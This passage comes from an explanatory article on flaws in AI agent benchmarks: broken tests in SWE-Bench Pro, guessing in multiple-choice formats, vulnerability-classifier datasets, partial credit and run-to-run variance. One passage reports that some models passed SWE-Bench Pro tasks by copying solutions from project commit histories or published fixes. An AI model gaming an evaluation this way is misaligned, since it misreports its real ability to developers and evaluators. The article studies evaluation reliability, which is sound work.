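The two reviews disagreed mainly about low-coverage tests. The engineers considered low coverage the main problem in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), and the agents in about 30 (4.1%). Without these tasks, the engineers' total drops to 180 and the agents' to 170, so the two reviews found about the same number of tasks where correct work could be unfairly rejected. These may not have been the same tasks, since the engineers' choice of category overlapped with the agents' in only 74% of cases.

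Low-coverage tests may well be more common than either count suggests, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which can reveal an unfair test but are less useful for finding one that accepts incomplete work. The LessWrong audit chose its tasks at random and found that tests were often lenient.

### How a model can pass a broken task

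According to OpenAI, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Agentpedia, a reference site that reproduces scores from Anthropic's documentation, lists the 80.3% under Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. That score means about 587 passes and 144 failures. Even if every one of the failures was on a broken task, the model must have passed many other broken tasks:

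| Estimate of broken tasks | Number broken | Fewest the model can have passed |
|---|---|---|
| 27.4% (agents and a researcher) | 200 | 56 (28%) |
| About 30% (OpenAI's overall estimate) | 219 | 75 (34%) |
| 34.1% (engineers) | 249 | 105 (42%) |

These are minimums, calculated as if the model had solved every sound task. If it failed 5% of the sound tasks, it must have passed about 101 of the 219 broken ones, or 46%.

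Low-coverage tests explain part of this, since they are easy to pass. But the engineers counted only 69 such tasks, so the model must also have passed at least 36 of the 180 tasks whose main flaw was something else. An unfair test may reject most correct solutions but still accept those that resemble the human programmer's. A strong model that has read the rest of the code might follow the project's conventions and arrive at the expected name, which takes some skill, though not quite the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

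A model may also already know the answer. Agentpedia lists Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, an average of about 22 or 23 failures, so it must have passed at least 59 of the 82 problems that OpenAI had called "extremely difficult or impossible". If those 82 were all impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from good guesses and how much from memory, so a score far above the supposed limit is not clear evidence of better programming.

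The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its ranking of coding agents in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied the solution from the project's commit history, the record of changes to its code. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, cites a test by the AI code editor company Cursor. One model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor blocked its access to the published fixes. On 731 tasks, that 14.1-point drop is about 103 passes, more than the 75 that OpenAI's overall estimate leaves unexplained, although some of the lost passes were presumably on sound tasks.

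Evaluators can prevent this kind of copying. For its own runs of SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes all project history after the date of the issue and cuts off network access. These steps don't remove anything a model memorized during training.

### Audits by other companies

Datacurve, a company that makes training data and benchmarks for coding agents, audited SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve took 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 30 from its own new benchmark, DeepSWE, and ran ten model configurations three times on each. A model then judged whether each change solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of the solutions the judge considered wrong and rejected 24% of those it considered correct, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve's own summary gives slightly different figures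 for SWE-Bench Pro, with 8% false positives and 25% false negatives.

If those error rates applied to every agent, an agent that truly solved a share q of the tasks would score

0.76q + 0.085(1 − q)

A perfect agent would score 76%, and one that solved half the tasks would score 42%. These errors lower the scores of good agents and shrink the differences between agents by about a third.

Claude Mythos 5's 80.3% is higher than this formula allows for a perfect agent, so either the model passed unfair tests more often than the agents in Datacurve's sample or the 24% is too high. The 24% could easily be too high, because if most errors come from the task, 30 tasks leave an uncertainty of about 15 points either way, however many runs there are. The judge could also have been too generous, since judges often accept faulty code when they only read it. But a generally lenient judge would also have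 reported many false fails on DeepSWE, and this one reported hardly any. Datacurve had a commercial interest in the comparison, but its finding that false fails outnumber false passes is consistent with OpenAI's.

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams' work, made a similar discovery by accident, described in *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken*. While testing its own model judge on about 100 of the benchmark's tasks, it found 152 code changes that the judge had scored highly but that had failed the benchmark's tests. It first treated all of these as the judge's mistakes. Some were, but many of the changes solved the problem in a different way from the human fix.

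The same may be true of some errors in Li's study, where the judges seemed biased towards stronger agents' failed changes. On a task like Pylint's, a strong agent is more likely to write a working fix that the tests reject, and a judge that accepted it would be right. To estimate how much of the effect this explains, researchers would have to repeat the comparison on tasks with sound tests.

### What has replaced SWE-Bench Pro

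A commenter on the LessWrong post had audited the whole benchmark and found that 15% to 24% of its tasks were unsolvable. The commenter had reported this in the benchmark's code repository and received no reply.

OpenAI has not recommended a successor to SWE-Bench Pro. It asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models, because programmers write a project's own tests to check one particular change, not to recognise every correct solution. Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index, which changed the ranking considerably. GPT-5.5, working in Codex, had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the index's other tests. The switch raised GPT-5.5's overall score from 65 to 76, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code (73) and just behind Claude Fable 5 (77). OpenAI therefore stood to gain from the benchmark's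 retirement, but its audit is more believable because others had already found the same kinds of flaw.

DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 projects in five programming languages. Epoch AI explains that DeepSWE's makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. DeepSWE's hand-written tests check what the code does instead of how it does it. Datacurve puts the average reference solution at 668 lines, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro.

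Hand-written tasks can still be faulty. *Auditing DeepSWE*, an independent audit, found that four of the 113 reference solutions fail their own tests, for reasons it could not establish. Hand-written tasks are also hard to produce in large numbers, and smaller benchmarks give less precise scores. For an agent that passes 60% of tasks, the 95% confidence interval is about 9 points either way with 113 tasks and less than 4 with 731, although DeepSWE's four runs per task narrow the first interval somewhat. A smaller benchmark with sound tests is still the better choice if a quarter of the larger one's tasks can reject correct work.

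In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that leaderboard maintainers publish an audit trail containing audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be only slightly less precise. Dropping the 249 tasks that OpenAI's engineers judged broken would leave 482, and the 95% interval for a score of 80% would widen from ±2.9 to ±3.6 percentage points. But the second score will be too high if auditors look for bad tasks mainly among those that models fail, because they are then more likely to remove a hard but fair task by mistake than an easy one.

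## Yes-or-no questions and pass-or-fail verdicts: data analysis and bug finding

Yes-or-no questions and pass-or-fail verdicts can both lose information, even when a benchmark's tests are sound. An agent can score points by guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a piece of code contains a security flaw. When open-ended work gets a single pass-or-fail verdict, a near miss counts the same as a complete failure.

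### One set of analyses, three answer formats

BixBench, which the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2025, tests agents on biological data analysis. It began with 53 scenarios and 296 questions, according to *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks requiring multi-step reasoning*, and later versions have 205 questions. The agent gets data files from real research, then writes and runs code to analyse them. For example, it might have to find the genes whose activity changed in one strain of an organism and calculate what percentage of them also changed in another.

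*Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of scoring the answers. In the open format, the agent writes its own answer and a model judge compares it with an expert's. The second format is multiple choice with four options, and the third adds a fifth option, "insufficient information". In both multiple-choice formats, the agent does the same analysis and writes the same answer as in the open format, and a second model then chooses the option that fits that answer.

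Weidener and colleagues scored their own agent, Deep Research, in all three formats. It got 100 of the 205 questions right (48.8%) in the open format, 113 (55.1%) with five options and 132 (64.4%) with four. The second model worked from the agent's open answers, so the 32 extra correct answers with four options came from the format, not from better analysis.

Most of that gain looks like luck. If the second model kept all 100 correct answers, it chose the right option on 32 of the 105 questions the agent got wrong, or 30%. Random guessing would have got about 26 right.

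There is a standard correction for guessing. If an agent knows the answer to a share s of the questions and picks at random among k options on the rest, its expected score is p = s + (1 − s)/k. Solving for s gives

s = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

| Agent | Score with four options | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33% | 11% |
| Claude, as tested in 2025 | 40% | 20% |
| Deep Research | 64.4% | 53% |

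The correction brings Deep Research close to its open-format score of 48.8%. It also increases Deep Research's lead over GPT-4o, from about twice the score to about five times. The corrected scores of the two older models are roughly in line with open-format scores, which *Speak to a Protein* puts near 17% for the leading models of the time.

The formula assumes that an agent either knows the answer or has no idea. An agent that can rule out two of the four options on every question will score about 50%, and the correction will credit it with knowing a third of the answers. There is some evidence that this happens on BixBench. *CoRefine* (2026) describes a test in which models answered the multiple-choice questions without any data to analyse. One model scored 38.5%, while random guessing on 205 questions would usually give between 19% and 31%. Either the wording of the options or general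 knowledge of biology must have helped.

When that model could also answer "insufficient information", its score fell to 3.4%. Declining was usually the right response, because nobody can calculate a percentage from a dataset they haven't seen, so 3.4% is probably a better estimate of what the model could work out than 38.5%. *CoRefine* instead treats the lower score as a sign of excessive caution.

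A refusal option makes the score depend partly on how willing the agent is to guess, so two agents that know the same amount will get different scores if one declines more often. Evaluators can fix this by deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer on a four-option question and nothing for declining. A random guess then gains nothing on average, because it earns one point a quarter of the time and loses a third of a point the rest of the time.

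### Open questions with more than one defensible answer

Open questions practically rule out lucky guesses, but they need a reference answer that every competent analyst would reach. Many of BixBench's questions don't have one. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 205 questions and found that some reference answers depended on choices the question never mentioned. One question asks about the number of genetic variants in a table where the same variant can fill several rows, so the answer depends on whether the analyst counts rows or distinct variants. In a different scenario, the zebra finch and jackdaw files of chromosome lengths are identical, so an agent can follow the instructions correctly and still get a meaningless result.

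Graders can also require too much numerical precision. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, another benchmark with numerical answers. The grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and used a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%.

Multiple choice hides some of these problems, because the second model can match a slightly different number to the nearest option. Repairing the questions would be better. For a subset called BixBench-Verified-50, experts removed or rewrote ambiguous questions and corrected wrong reference answers. *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* reports that by April 2026 agents had nearly reached the maximum score on this subset, compared with 17–21% in the original study.

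Better questions explain only part of that rise. On all 205 questions, including the faulty ones, Shao and colleagues' agent answered 82.4% correctly in the open format. The scaffold made a big difference there too. With GPT-5.4, the agent scored 79.0%, but only 42.4% when the developers removed its library of written procedures for common analyses.

Any report of a BixBench score should therefore state the answer format. In *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence*, the company mirrorphysics announced a score of 92% on the 50 verified questions, using multiple choice without a refusal option and a majority vote over several attempts. Correcting for guessing lowers this only to 89%, since an agent that can answer nearly every question rarely has to guess. The majority vote may have a larger effect on the score, because it gives the agent several attempts at each question where others had one.

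### How many questions it takes to tell two agents apart

Guessing also makes it harder to tell which of two agents is better. On yes-or-no questions, an agent that can solve 40% and guesses on the rest scores 40% + 30% = 70%. One that can solve 50% scores 75%, so a 10-point difference in ability becomes a 5-point difference in scores.

The number of questions needed to detect a difference between scores p₁ and p₂ is proportional to

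[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Halving the gap would by itself quadruple the number of questions needed. Scores of 70–75% vary a little less by chance than scores of 40–50%, which brings the ratio down to 3.2. The last column below shows how many questions each agent must answer for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level, if the agents get separate sets of questions.

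| Format | Scores of the two agents | Questions per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 40% and 50% | About 385 |
| Four options | 55% and 62.5% | About 670 |
| Yes or no | 70% and 75% | About 1,250 |

The correction for guessing can't make up for this. It widens the 5-point gap back to 10 points, but it also doubles the standard error.

For a simple quiz, it may be worth asking three times as many questions to get answers that a program can mark instantly. This usually isn't worthwhile for agents, because each question can require a long and expensive run, even when the final answer is easy to mark.

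### Asking whether a function is vulnerable

Research on finding security flaws with machine learning has relied heavily on yes-or-no questions. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers that leading journals and conferences published between 2020 and 2024. In 88% of them, the task was to decide whether a single function, meaning a self-contained block of code, had a security flaw. These papers test classifiers, which are programs trained to sort things into categories. The classifiers receive only the text of the function and, unlike an agent, can't open other files or run the program.

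Often a function's text isn't enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. A function in TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library, divides by a number called num_splits. If another part of the program can call the function with num_splits set to zero, the program can crash, which an attacker could exploit. The division causes no problem if every caller checks the number first, but those checks wouldn't appear in the function's text.

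To find out how common this is, two security researchers on the team spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions that three popular datasets label as vulnerable. They concluded that only 151 were. For all 151, they needed information from outside the function to establish the flaw. They also examined 90 functions the datasets label as secure, and for 82 of them they could devise a program in which the function would be vulnerable.

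The finding about the 151 functions is the more convincing of the two. With no exceptions in 151, the share of flaws that someone could confirm from the function alone is probably below 2%. The other finding is weaker because most functions can be dangerous in a program designed to misuse them. The text of a function can still be useful, though. A function that divides without checking for zero is more likely to be a problem than one that checks, so a classifier could help a human reviewer decide where to look first.

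The published scores may not show even that much skill. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word appears in a function, without the order of the words. The table compares its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, with those of the best published techniques and of a program that always answers "vulnerable". That program's scores follow from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset.

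| Dataset | Labelled vulnerable | Always "vulnerable" | Word counts | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

On BigVul, word counts alone come close to the best score, so a technique can do well there without understanding the code. On Devign, the best published technique scores barely higher than a program that ignores its input. Accuracy, the share of functions classified correctly, is more informative for Devign because its two classes are nearly equal in size. Always answering "secure" would be 52% accurate, while word counts reached 63% and the best technique reached 68%.

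DiverseVul is an exception, because word counts did no better than answering "vulnerable" every time, while the best technique scored 0.48. That technique must have picked up something more than word frequencies, though it could still be a quirk of the dataset. Risse and colleagues acknowledge they haven't proved that the leading techniques rely on such quirks, only that high scores are possible without finding flaws.

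### Why most alarms can be false

A score on yes-or-no questions also depends on the base rate, which is how often the true answer is yes. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of flawed functions and 90% of sound ones. If 1% of 10,000 functions are flawed, it finds 90 of the 100 flawed functions but also raises false alarms about 990 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

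| Share of functions with a flaw | Alarms that are correct | Accuracy of always answering "secure" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 4.5%, as in BigVul | 30% | 95.5% |
| 1% | 8% | 99% |

The detector's accuracy is 90% in every row. It looks excellent on a balanced test set, but a programmer who uses it where flaws are rare will waste most of their time on false alarms. At a base rate of 1%, half of the alarms would be correct only if the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of sound functions. Evaluators therefore need to report its error rates for flawed and sound code separately, so users can work out what to expect at their own base rate.

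Risse and colleagues suggest instead requiring a test case that proves the flaw exists by triggering it in the real program. Agent benchmarks can require demonstrated results like this because an agent can read the whole codebase and run it. SWE-bench, for example, requires a working fix rather than a yes-or-no answer about a bug. Anthropic sketches a similar security task in which an agent must fix a login system that accepts empty passwords. Tests then check that the system rejects them.

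A random guess has almost no chance of producing a working fix or a test that triggers a particular flaw. Requiring such proof also largely solves the problem of false alarms. If each of the detector's 1,080 alarms had to come with a test case, running the tests would automatically eliminate the 990 false ones. A benchmark that requires proof can measure how many known flaws an agent finds, but it can't show that a program has none, because the agent may fail to trigger a flaw that exists.

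### Five requirements, one verdict

Open-ended work usually has to meet several requirements. If an agent meets each of five requirements 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all five in 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of its runs. Pass-or-fail verdicts alone wouldn't show whether the agent usually falls slightly short or fails completely.

| Each requirement met | All five met |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
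| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

A steady improvement on each requirement can therefore look like a sudden leap in the pass rate. The pass rate also depends on how the failures are related. Suppose an agent meets each of five requirements 80% of the time. If it misses all five whenever it misses one, the pass rate is 80%. If it misses exactly one in every run, the pass rate is zero.

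A single verdict is still useful when a user wants to know how often they can use an agent's work without correcting it. The answer is 33%, and an average of 80% would mislead them. Giving a single verdict also requires the evaluator to decide what counts as success. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict, and recommends rewriting any task that doesn't meet this standard.

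Pass-or-fail grading can be faster too, which may partly explain why judgments took much less time on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval. Two verdicts also give graders fewer ways to disagree than a ten-point scale does, although some of the extra agreement is chance. Graders still often disagree if the criterion is vague, as Im's annotators did when they judged policy compliance.

### Partial credit

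Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer's identity but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. A developer wants to see that difference, even though neither agent completes the task.

Partial credit can also reduce the number of tasks needed to compare agents, particularly if the tasks are hard. Suppose each task has five independent requirements, and one agent meets each of them 50% of the time and another 55%. The agents meet all five, and so pass, on 3% and 5% of tasks, and an evaluator would need about 1,700 tasks per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the score were the share of requirements met, about 310 would be enough. If the agents meet each requirement 80% and 85% of the time, the evaluator would need about 270 tasks per agent with pass-or-fail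 scoring and 180 with partial credit. Partial credit would not reduce the number of tasks if the agents always met or missed all the requirements together.

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), Edison Scientific's successor to BixBench, combines partial credit with pass-or-fail decisions. An agent gets the raw data behind a published study and has to reproduce its result files, such as tables of gene activity. The 20 tasks require 138 files in total. A program compares each file with the published version and scores it from 0 to 1. A file passes at 0.80 or above, and the task's score is the share of files that pass. Runs averaged 6.8 hours and $43 per task, so scoring several files from each run is much cheaper than adding tasks.

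The best of the 13 models in the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.48. Edison Scientific now lists Gemini 4 Argon first at 0.523, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 0.515. If each file independently had a 52.3% chance of passing, a model would get every file right on about 4% of tasks with five files, the median number. If each task got a single verdict that required every file to be right, the top-ranked model might pass one of the 20 tasks or none.

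The cutoff of 0.80 is open to question. Experts rated 25 files for how well they preserved the biological meaning of the originals. The files rated 4 or 5 out of 5 scored 0.80 on average, and Koch and colleagues made this average the pass mark. But some scores usually lie below any average, so the benchmark probably fails some files that experts would consider faithful. The program also multiplies separate measures, such as how many of the right rows and columns the file has and how closely the numbers match. A file that scores 0.92 on each of three measures gets 0.78 overall and fails.

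Partial credit doesn't help an agent that chooses a different but valid method, because the resulting file may not resemble the published one. Koch and colleagues avoid penalising such choices by specifying the methods in the instructions, so their benchmark measures whether an agent can carry out an analysis but not whether it can design one. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* describes another solution, which is to simulate the data and adjust each problem until reasonable analytical choices all lead to an accepted answer and plausible mistakes don't. This keeps the simplicity of a single correct result, but someone has to foresee the reasonable choices, and simulated data may be tidier than real data.

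A fractional score also doesn't show what went wrong. Claude Opus 5 lost points on three BixBench3 tasks because it formatted some files incorrectly, which is a different problem from misunderstanding the biology. On OmicsBench, a similar benchmark, the average scores of 12 models ranged from 0.43 to 0.57 without feedback. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) grouped descriptions of the failed attempts by similarity to find out why they failed. Some agents used their own statistical filters instead of the specified ones, and others wrote whole answers from memory.

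### Rubrics

A rubric, or marking scheme, gives partial credit for work that a program can't compare with a reference file. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* describes a life-science benchmark with 19,020 expert-written criteria, an average of 25 per task. OpenAI argues that a correct conclusion isn't enough if the answer overlooks an important limitation of an experiment, and that a partial answer can contain good reasoning.

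The total can be misleading if the criteria aren't equally important. With 25 equally weighted criteria, an answer that misses the one limitation that invalidates the experiment still gets 96%. Evaluators can give that criterion more weight or make it compulsory, as Cognition does with the blockers in FrontierCode, but then they are again making a pass-or-fail decision on the most important point. The Remote Labor Index found that a list of criteria can also miss faults in the work as a whole.

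Rubrics also usually need a person or a model judge to apply them. Anthropic warns that vague criteria lead to inconsistent grades. It suggests using a separate model judge for each aspect of the work, letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, and checking its grades against those of experts. This takes much more effort than running a test, and it makes most sense when the evaluator needs to know which parts of the work to improve.

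### Passing runs that went badly

A pass verdict also doesn't show how the agent reached its solution. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined this in runs of eight models on SWE-bench Verified, all using the OpenHands scaffold. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. The main analysis covers 1,815 runs on 47 tasks, and 1,136 of those runs passed the tests.

The researchers labelled each step of a run as exploring the code, changing it, checking the result or bookkeeping. For each task, they merged several passing runs into a branching map of approaches that had worked, leaving out the run they were scoring. They scored each run from 0 to 100 based on how much of the map it covered and how orderly its progress was, and took off points for going back and forth or blindly repeating failed actions.

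They called a passing run a "Lucky Pass" if it scored below 47. There were 122 of these, or 10.7% of all passes, and they sorted them into five groups:

| Type of run | Number |
|---|---|
| Many disorganised attempts until one worked | 42 |
| An incomplete fix that the tests accepted | 41 |
| A short fix that the agent never checked | 19 |
| A valid but unusual approach | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

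The 15 valid but unusual runs arguably shouldn't be counted, and without them the rate falls to 9.4%. The 41 incomplete fixes are mainly a failure of the tests, which should have rejected them. In the remaining 66 runs, or 5.8% of the passes, the problem was mainly how the agent worked.

All these rates depend on the cutoff of 47, which Sahoo and colleagues took from a pilot study. There, it was roughly the value that best separated passing runs from failing ones on a related score. They didn't ask experts which passing runs were badly done, so a different cutoff could be just as reasonable.

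The share of passes that were Lucky Passes differed widely between models: 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 18.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Ranking the models by the average process score of their passing runs, instead of by pass rate, changed every model's position. GPT-4o rose from eighth to third, although its average includes only the 35% of its runs that passed.

The ranking barely changes if Lucky Passes don't count as passes. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate drops from 77.3% to about 63%, but it stays in third place, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex swap positions. The ordinary pass rate was good enough for choosing the most capable of these models.

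Whether a disorderly process matters depends on the use. If a fix is correct, the project's maintainers have little reason to care how many attempts it took. Sahoo and colleagues point out that trial and error is riskier where tests are expensive or actions can't be undone. A disorderly process also matters to developers who train new models on successful runs, since the models may learn the bad habits along with the solutions.

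The name "Lucky Pass" suggests that the agent might well fail the same task on another try. Sahoo and colleagues classified the runs by how they unfolded, which doesn't establish this. Their data average nearly five runs per model and task, enough for a first check of whether models get Lucky Passes mainly on tasks they otherwise fail.

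## The same coding agents run ten times

An agent that finds a fix after many disorganised attempts might fail the same task on another day, and the only way to find out is to run it again. In a study published in February 2026, Bjarnason and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm ran the same agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total.

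They used three models that anyone can download. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model with extra training in programming, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from the company Mistral. All three are far behind today's best models. Each model ran in two scaffolds. Nano-agent is a minimal one that the researchers wrote themselves, and R2E-Gym is the one DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. In each scaffold, the researchers ran each model at two temperature settings, which control how random its choice of words is. This made 12 setups with ten full runs each. The table gives the average score of each setup, with the standard deviation between full runs in brackets.

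| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4% (0.7) | 23.9% (1.4) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% (1.2) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4% (1.0) | 34.4% (1.5) |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4% (1.0) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5% (1.1) | 34.9% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8% (1.6) | 35.4% (1.7) |

Each setup's best and worst full runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The widest gap was for Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0, which scored from 60.6% to 66.6%. Such gaps grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better guide to how far off a single score can be. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two full runs of the same agent will differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time. Developers often announce improvements of this size after a single full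 run.

Chance can't plausibly explain large differences, such as Devstral-2 scoring about 29 points higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym.

### Why temperature zero doesn't make runs identical

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score z for every possible next token, and the software turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The temperature T determines how strongly the draw favours the top scorers:

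probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the model, at a temperature of 1, would choose between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%. At 0.2, the setting Mistral recommends for Devstral-2, the probabilities become 88% and 12%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 100%. At zero, the software takes the token with the highest score, so in theory every run should be the same.

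The scores at temperature 0 still had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points. One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server running a language model splits its sums among many processors and handles several requests at once, so the order of the additions can change from one run to the next. An error this small changes which token is chosen only when two tokens have almost the same score, but that is likely to happen at some point in a run of many thousands of tokens. The agent's tools can also behave slightly differently each time, for example by taking longer to respond.

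Once one token differs between two runs, the model generates all later tokens from different text. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median pair of runs first differed at the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th at temperature 0. For all the models, runs typically split within the first 1% of the run.

In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change Django's Paginator, which divides long lists into pages, so that programs could loop over the pages directly. Two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. In the first, the model then planned to search for the Paginator class, and in the second, it planned to check Django's source code. The first run searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

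Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, because a small early difference has more time to grow. This is plausible, but they didn't compare short tasks with long ones. They also observe that variation never fell at temperature 0 and sometimes rose. The rise could easily be luck, since with only ten scores, the true standard deviation might be about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

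Setting the temperature to zero can also weaken the agent. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's scores barely changed. An evaluator who chose zero to get repeatable results would have badly underestimated DeepSWE-preview and still seen its results vary between runs.

### One success in five attempts, or five in five

Repeated runs make it possible to estimate pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (success in all k). For a task that the agent solved in c of m runs, the formulas are

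pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

If an agent solved a task in 5 of 10 runs, there are 252 ways to pick five of those runs. One of these sets contains only failures, so pass@5 is 251/252, or 99.6%, and one contains only successes, so pass^5 is 1/252, or 0.4%.

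These values are more extreme than those for a fair coin, which has a 96.9% chance of at least one head in five tosses and a 3.1% chance of five heads. The formulas are based on drawing five different runs from the ten recorded, and only one possible draw contains all five failures. But an agent with a true 50% chance of success will sometimes solve the task in three or eight of ten runs instead of five. Averaged over all the possible results, the formulas give 96.9% and 3.1%. They are therefore reliable for the average of 500 tasks, but 99.6% is a poor estimate of the agent's chances on this one.

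DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0 solved 34.4% of tasks on one attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts and 15.5% in all five. If it had had a 34.4% chance of solving every task, it would have solved 88% at least once in five attempts and 0.5% every time. If it had always solved some tasks and never solved the others, all three figures would have been 34.4%. The measured figures lie between these extremes. In five attempts, the agent would fail every time on 47.1% of tasks and succeed every time on 15.5%, so the result would be the same on about 63% of them. Runs of the same task almost always differ early on, but these differences usually don't change whether the agent solves it.

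Devstral-2 in nano-agent was steadier, scoring 63.5% on one attempt, 76.2% when at least one of five attempts had to succeed and 49.1% when all five did. Bjarnason and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models are more consistent. But Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 gained 24.9 points with five attempts instead of one, more than any other setup, so the scaffold must matter too.

Pass@5 matters to a user only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt. A programmer with good tests can run the agent five times and keep the change that passes. Without good tests, the programmer has five different changes and no easy way to tell which one works. For an agent that deals with customers unsupervised, pass^5 is more informative because each failure affects a customer.

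### Variation between runs and between tasks

As Miller's example showed, repeats reduce the luck in how an agent does on each task, but not the luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of error:

total variance = variance from the choice of tasks + variance between runs

For pass-or-fail results, the total variance of a pass rate is p(1 − p)/n, the square of its standard error. For DeepSWE-preview's 34.4%, this is 0.344 × 0.656 / 500, or about 4.5 squared points, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points. The measured variance between full runs is 1.5², or about 2.25 squared points, so differences between runs account for about half of the total and the choice of tasks accounts for the rest.

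| Tasks | Attempts at each | 95% interval for a score of 34.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | ±4.2 points |
| 500 | 2 | ±3.6 points |
| 500 | 10 | ±3.1 points |
| 500 | Unlimited | ±2.9 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | ±1.3 points |

Running 500 tasks ten times each takes as many runs as running 5,000 tasks once each, but using 5,000 tasks gives a confidence interval less than half as wide.

Making an agent more repeatable doesn't necessarily make its score more accurate either. Wang found that the total variance on CRUXEval, a test of how well models understand code, was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.2 most of it came from the choice of questions, and at 0.8 most came from the model's varying answers. An evaluator who looked only at repeated runs would have thought the scores at 0.2 were more precise.

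Wang gives an extreme example in which two models take a test of 100 true-or-false questions, and each gives the same answers every time. The first gets 50 right and the second 52. Repeating the test would never change the scores, but a different set of 100 questions could easily have put the first model ahead. Wang therefore criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for publishing confidence intervals that include only the variation between runs.

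Ignoring the variation from the choice of tasks is legitimate if only these exact tasks matter. It also does little harm when an evaluator compares two very similar agents, because a batch of hard tasks lowers both scores. Repeats can then make an ambiguous result clear. In one of Wang's examples, two versions of a model had the same starting point but different training. On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of tasks added about a sixth as much to the standard error of the difference as variation between runs. With one attempt per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. It rose to 3.5 when Wang averaged the results over five successive stages of training.

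### How many runs a comparison needs

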